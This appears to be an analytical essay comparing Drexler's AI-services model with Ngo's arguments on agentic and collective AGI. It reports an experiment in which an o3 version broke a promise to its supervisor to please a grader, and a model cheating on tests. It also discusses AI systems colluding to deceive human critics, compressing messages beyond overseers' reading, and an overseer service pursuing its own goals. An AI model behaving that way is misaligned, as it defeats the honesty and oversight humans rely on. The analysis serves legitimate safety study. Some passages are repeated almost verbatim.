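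AI leaders argued over that prospect in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car, which is close to Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions. These statements support Drexler's expectation that people at the top will want to keep their authority, but they are poor evidence of what those people would do if a rival gained an advantage by giving up its own.

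### From useful agents to large goals

The market can favour agents without favouring the large-scale goals that Ngo's agency premise requires. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agentic products, uses "autonomy" to mean that a system works without a human in the loop, not that it has a will of its own. A coding agent that plans for an hour and adapts when a test fails has several of Ngo's six traits, but its goal may extend no further than the code it is writing.

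Ngo describes two ways AIs could cross this gap. First, he expects developers to want AIs that pursue goals over years, for jobs such as chief executive, and to try to train them to do so. Second, AIs could cross it by accident. He argues that an AI's goals will be defined in terms of its concepts, so when a concept expands to cover new situations, the goal will expand too. An AI that learned to value some kind of object in a simulation might also value its counterparts in the much larger real world. AIs trained by competing with each other might keep trying to outdo each other at any scale.

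Recent work on reward-seeking gives this idea its first serious tests. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model might find a way to cheat on a test but do the task properly because it predicts that the grader would probably notice the cheating. It would then behave as the developers wanted, but for a reason that might not hold once nobody was grading.

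That makes reward-seeking hard to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, dealt with the problem by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain behaviour and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the behaviour is *f*, the measure of reward-seeking is

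gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the grader opposes it

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 other coding tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation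 marks, the late versions were also more likely than earlier ones to choose what they believed the grader rewarded.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that reinforcement-learning systems "do not seek RL rewards". He meant that a reward is a signal for adjusting a system, and the finished system need not pursue it. The o3 results show that a finished system can come to pursue something very close to reward. They also fit Ngo's account of goals, since the model applied a general idea, "what the grader wants", to preferences it had only read about.

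The goal itself was limited, however, since a model can seek a grader's approval without having any long-term plans. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might instead seek approval to serve a further aim, such as avoiding modification, which would be much closer to what Ngo fears. Their method cannot distinguish between these two motives. It is also unclear how common the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

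Such findings also bear on Ngo's condition that alignment problems stay mild until AGI is near. By 2026 METR had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The use of agents kept growing even though developers and users could see these problems. The economic argument may therefore need only a weaker condition than Ngo's, that agents earn their users more than their misbehaviour costs them.

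Competition might encourage reward-seeking indirectly, by leading developers to train models on more kinds of task. A trick that works in one of a hundred training environments is reinforced only there, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a study of a simplified mathematical model, found that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

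Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several training setups. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

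Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simplest form,

Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *t*) / *W*

Here *t* is how strongly a response shows the trait, *w* is how much training favours that response, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*T* is the change in the trait's average level. The trait spreads whenever it correlates with success in training. In simulations where the reward did not depend on the trait, the trait became more common if it was correlated with good actions and rarer if it was correlated with bad ones. Similar effects appeared in small language models.

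If these results carry over to large models, the selection that Ngo thinks agency requires could be indirect. A tendency to plan far ahead could spread because it goes along with success on long tasks, which companies increasingly want AI to do.

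## Whether many AI systems together act as one agent

Even if every AI agent had only a small goal, a large group of them might behave like one agent with a much bigger goal. This matters especially for Drexler, because CAIS relies on many systems working together. He noticed that people discussing AI safety often assumed that a set of rational, highly capable AIs would act as a single agent, and he called the case for that assumption "extraordinarily weak".

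### Drexler's case that services stay separate

Drexler argues partly from decision theory. A rational agent has a utility function, but a group of rational agents need not have one, because there is no standard way to combine the members' utilities.

A group of AI systems can have inconsistent preferences even if each system's preferences are consistent. Suppose three systems choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Adding up the systems' scores instead of counting votes doesn't solve the problem, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Doubling every number in one system's function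 leaves that system's choices unchanged but doubles its influence on the total.

Drexler adds that members of a group of AI systems can work against each other, and a client may want them to. One AI system can propose a plan while another looks for flaws in it. Developers were already training some neural networks in pairs, with one producing fake images and the other trying to spot them.

The objection he considers more fundamental is that someone dealing with a group of agents can consult one of them, or its competitor, without involving the rest. Treating the group as a single agent means assuming that nobody can do this.

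These arguments show that services need not form a single agent, but they don't rule it out. A company can pursue a strategy even though a customer can phone one department without phoning another. A group without a utility function can also be dangerous, just as individual people can be dangerous even though their preferences are often inconsistent.

Drexler accepts that a world of AI services would tend to gain resources, improve its technology and protect itself, much as a dangerous agent would. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth toward light. In his model, they come from local incentives. For example, an AI service typically gains resources by being worth paying for. The world economy already has the same tendencies. Drexler grants that thinking of an economy as having a will can be useful, but he warns against treating it as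 an agent that plans.

A group could also become dangerous if its members secretly cooperated to deceive people. Drexler considers this risk for a set of superintelligent question-answering systems, none of which people can fully trust. He argues that collusion becomes harder as there are more systems and as their knowledge and roles differ more. Developers would often want such variety anyway, so they can compare answers and have independent critics find mistakes. If any one critic can expose a deceptive answer, the deception works only if every critic takes part.

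This argument is weaker now that many AI products are built on the same few foundation models, because Drexler himself lists similarity between systems among the conditions that make collusion easier.

Drexler took the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour seriously, partly because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and he called for more study of how to avoid it. He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, so he thought researchers would have plenty of experience with them and a powerful agent would not take humanity by surprise. That experience will help only if the small failures are noticeable and resemble the large ones.

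### Ngo's collective AGI

Ngo argues that training an advanced AI is expensive but running another copy costs much less, so people who want more work done will run many copies. If the copies are producing new knowledge, they will work more efficiently by sharing it. He therefore expects that people will by default deploy superintelligence as a collective AGI, a group of AGIs that divides up tasks too hard for a single member. In his May 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*, he compares such a group to humanity. He argues that chimpanzees were in trouble because millions of humans built up a shared culture, not because any single human was clever enough to take over the world.

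Drexler's services do different jobs, and one service may be unable to do another's. Each member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent and can change roles. The members may start out identical, and each might have large-scale goals of its own.

*AGI safety from first principles* applies the six traits of agency to groups as well as to single systems. The traits don't all have to be in one neural network. If one AI makes plans, another monitors events and others act, the group might be a capable agent even though no member is highly agentic.

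How agentic the group becomes depends partly on training. Members that have learned mainly to cooperate are more likely to form a group with a coherent goal. Ngo expects training to also involve some competition, which would make the group less coherent. Competition might also increase short-term power-seeking, because each member would have learned to beat the others by gaining influence.

AIs that had never trained together would have to rely on more general skills to cooperate. They might still be able to cooperate in ways that people can't. For example, an AI could send a possible ally a copy of itself to inspect, as evidence that it was trustworthy. But Ngo also considers the possibility that more intelligent agents will find lying easier and detecting lies harder.

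Identical copies of one AI would understand each other well and largely share their goals, so people could predict much about the group by studying one copy. A group of specialists could be far more agentic than any of its members. Ngo sees a possible advantage in specialization, because people might be able to safely deploy some specialists without the others. This is close to Drexler's approach, but Drexler expects developers to keep abilities separate for practical reasons, while Ngo thinks they may have to do so deliberately.

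A group can also take power without acting as one agent. Ngo writes that humans took over the world without a unified plan, as many individuals over thousands of years tried to expand their own influence in the short term. Comments on a draft of his report raised colonisation as an example. European powers repeatedly fought each other and competed for the same territories, but between them they came to rule much of the world, and their lack of a common plan made little difference to the people they conquered.

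Colonisation shows that people could lose control to groups even if Drexler is right that groups are not single agents. But the colonial powers were full of people who wanted land, money and influence. A large group of translation systems has no such members, so the example gives more reason to worry about a collective of ambitious agents than about the services Drexler describes.

### How much difference numbers make

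Ngo thought a collective AGI would probably be less agentic than a single AGI of equal intelligence, because its members' goals might conflict. But in *AGIs as collectives* he warned that competition between members could make the whole group more dangerous, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

A collective might also be harder to correct. Developers can retrain a single AGI on a new objective, but when a group succeeds or fails, they may not know which member to reward. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may at first interfere with the others and make the group's results worse, so training discourages the skill.

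Ngo hoped that AIs in a group would be easier to understand, because they would have to communicate in a standard language. Developers could help by limiting how much information the AIs send each other. One reader replied that tight limits might make the messages harder to understand, because the AIs would compress them until they looked like random noise to anyone who couldn't decode them.

The same reader doubted that there is a clear line between one AI and many, and suggested some tests. One is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and checking whether both sides still pursue goals. A manager agent and its helpers would often count as separate AIs on this test, even if they had been working toward exactly the same goal, so we can learn little about how united AIs are by counting them.

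Another reader questioned whether making a collective less agentic would make it safer, because he thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe. Ngo answered that extreme agency is an important part of the main argument for risk, so reducing it should help if nothing else changes.

By 2022 Ngo put less weight on the difference between one AGI and many. In an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that many copies of the first AGI would be aligned if the original was, and misaligned if it wasn't. He rejected the idea that having many AIs removes the need to align each one, and recommended solving the problem for a single system first. Starting with a single system is sensible, but his claim about copies is doubtful, because each copy might do what its own user wants while the group does something that none of the users want.

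Ngo later tried to describe single agents and groups in the same terms. *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, which he published in 2025, treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. On that view, a group and a single mind are the same kind of thing, though the parts of one may cooperate better than the parts of the other.

### The coordinating service

Ngo's hardest case for Drexler is the system inside CAIS that coordinates the other services. Even if people have thousands of services, each limited and safe, something has to decide which ones to use for a new task, combine them and monitor the results. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* calls this system an overseer. To handle any task, an overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning. It would also have to follow a complex plan from start to finish, so developers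 could not train it only on short tasks, as they can a translation system.

If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Making each service safe would not prevent this, because every service might be doing the job it was built for. Better services would also give the overseer more power.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer out of bounded services. If so, their disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

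In Drexler's 2023 "open agency" model, roughly, some AI systems propose plans, others judge them, and others carry them out, while people make the important choices. If a city wanted a new hospital, one system might produce ten designs and several others might look for fire risks and hidden costs. The city council would choose a design, and further systems would order materials and schedule the builders. The system that produced the designs would have no power to act on them.

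This answers the claim that coordination requires one powerful agent. It works better for projects like a hospital, where there is time to compare plans, than for work in which plans change every hour. When plans change that quickly, the systems carrying them out must either send each change back for approval, which is slow, or revise the plan themselves, which makes them more like Ngo's overseer. The arrangement also depends on the judges recognising a bad plan when the planner may be as clever as they are.

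### Groups without a common purpose

For decades, most serious thinking about superintelligence concerned a single system. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, by elsiejang1, describes a growing body of work by researchers who expect AGI to arise from many interacting systems instead. A group of agents could have general ability even if none of its members did, as long as they could pass each task to an agent with the right skills or tools. This resembles CAIS, but the members are agents that delegate to each other, so the group might form without anyone designing it as a whole.

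Such a group could do harm without any common purpose. Suppose ten boat owners share a fishery, and each has a separate AI agent to run their boat. Catching an extra tonne of fish earns a boat's owner $100, but it leaves fewer fish to breed, which later costs each of the ten owners $20. An agent acting only in its owner's interest takes the extra tonne, because that owner gains $80 overall. If all ten agents do the same, each owner earns $100 and loses $200.

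Drexler pointed out that rational agents can reach outcomes that are worse for all of them than some alternative. He presented uncooperative agents as useful to an outside client, but in the fishing example the clients lose. The example also poses a problem for Ngo's claim about copies, since all ten agents could be copies of one system that serves its user faithfully. A single agent working for all the owners would leave the extra fish in the sea, but it would also control the whole fishery.

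In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues studied users' agents that shared resources, comparing groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served everybody. Across four simulated settings, the separate agents produced worse outcomes for the group. A likely reason is the problem seen in overfishing, where each boat gains by catching more but all the boats lose when the fish run out. Drexler had pointed out that rational agents can end up with results that are worse for all of them than some alternative. He presented uncooperative agents as useful to an outside client, but in these simulations the clients lost. A single agent for everyone would avoid that loss but would give one system control over the whole resource.

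### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Drexler and Ngo could each find support in a much larger group of agents that does cooperate. Suppose a research laboratory sets 10,000 agents to work on one hard mathematics problem. After four days they produce a proof, and a computer checks it. If every agent worked the whole time, the group did 960,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 110 years without stopping.

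Drexler could count this as a service. The laboratory set a bounded task with a definite end. Because a computer can check the proof, nobody has to trust the agents or follow how they cooperated. Using many agents would not by itself give the group any goal beyond solving the problem.

If each agent were generally intelligent, Ngo could call the same group a collective AGI. The laboratory would have fitted a century of agent time into four days by running many agents at once, all working toward one result. An organisation could give a group of that size a much larger goal, such as running a company for ten years. No computer could check the answer at the end of the week, so the people in charge would have to judge the agents' decisions while the work was going on.
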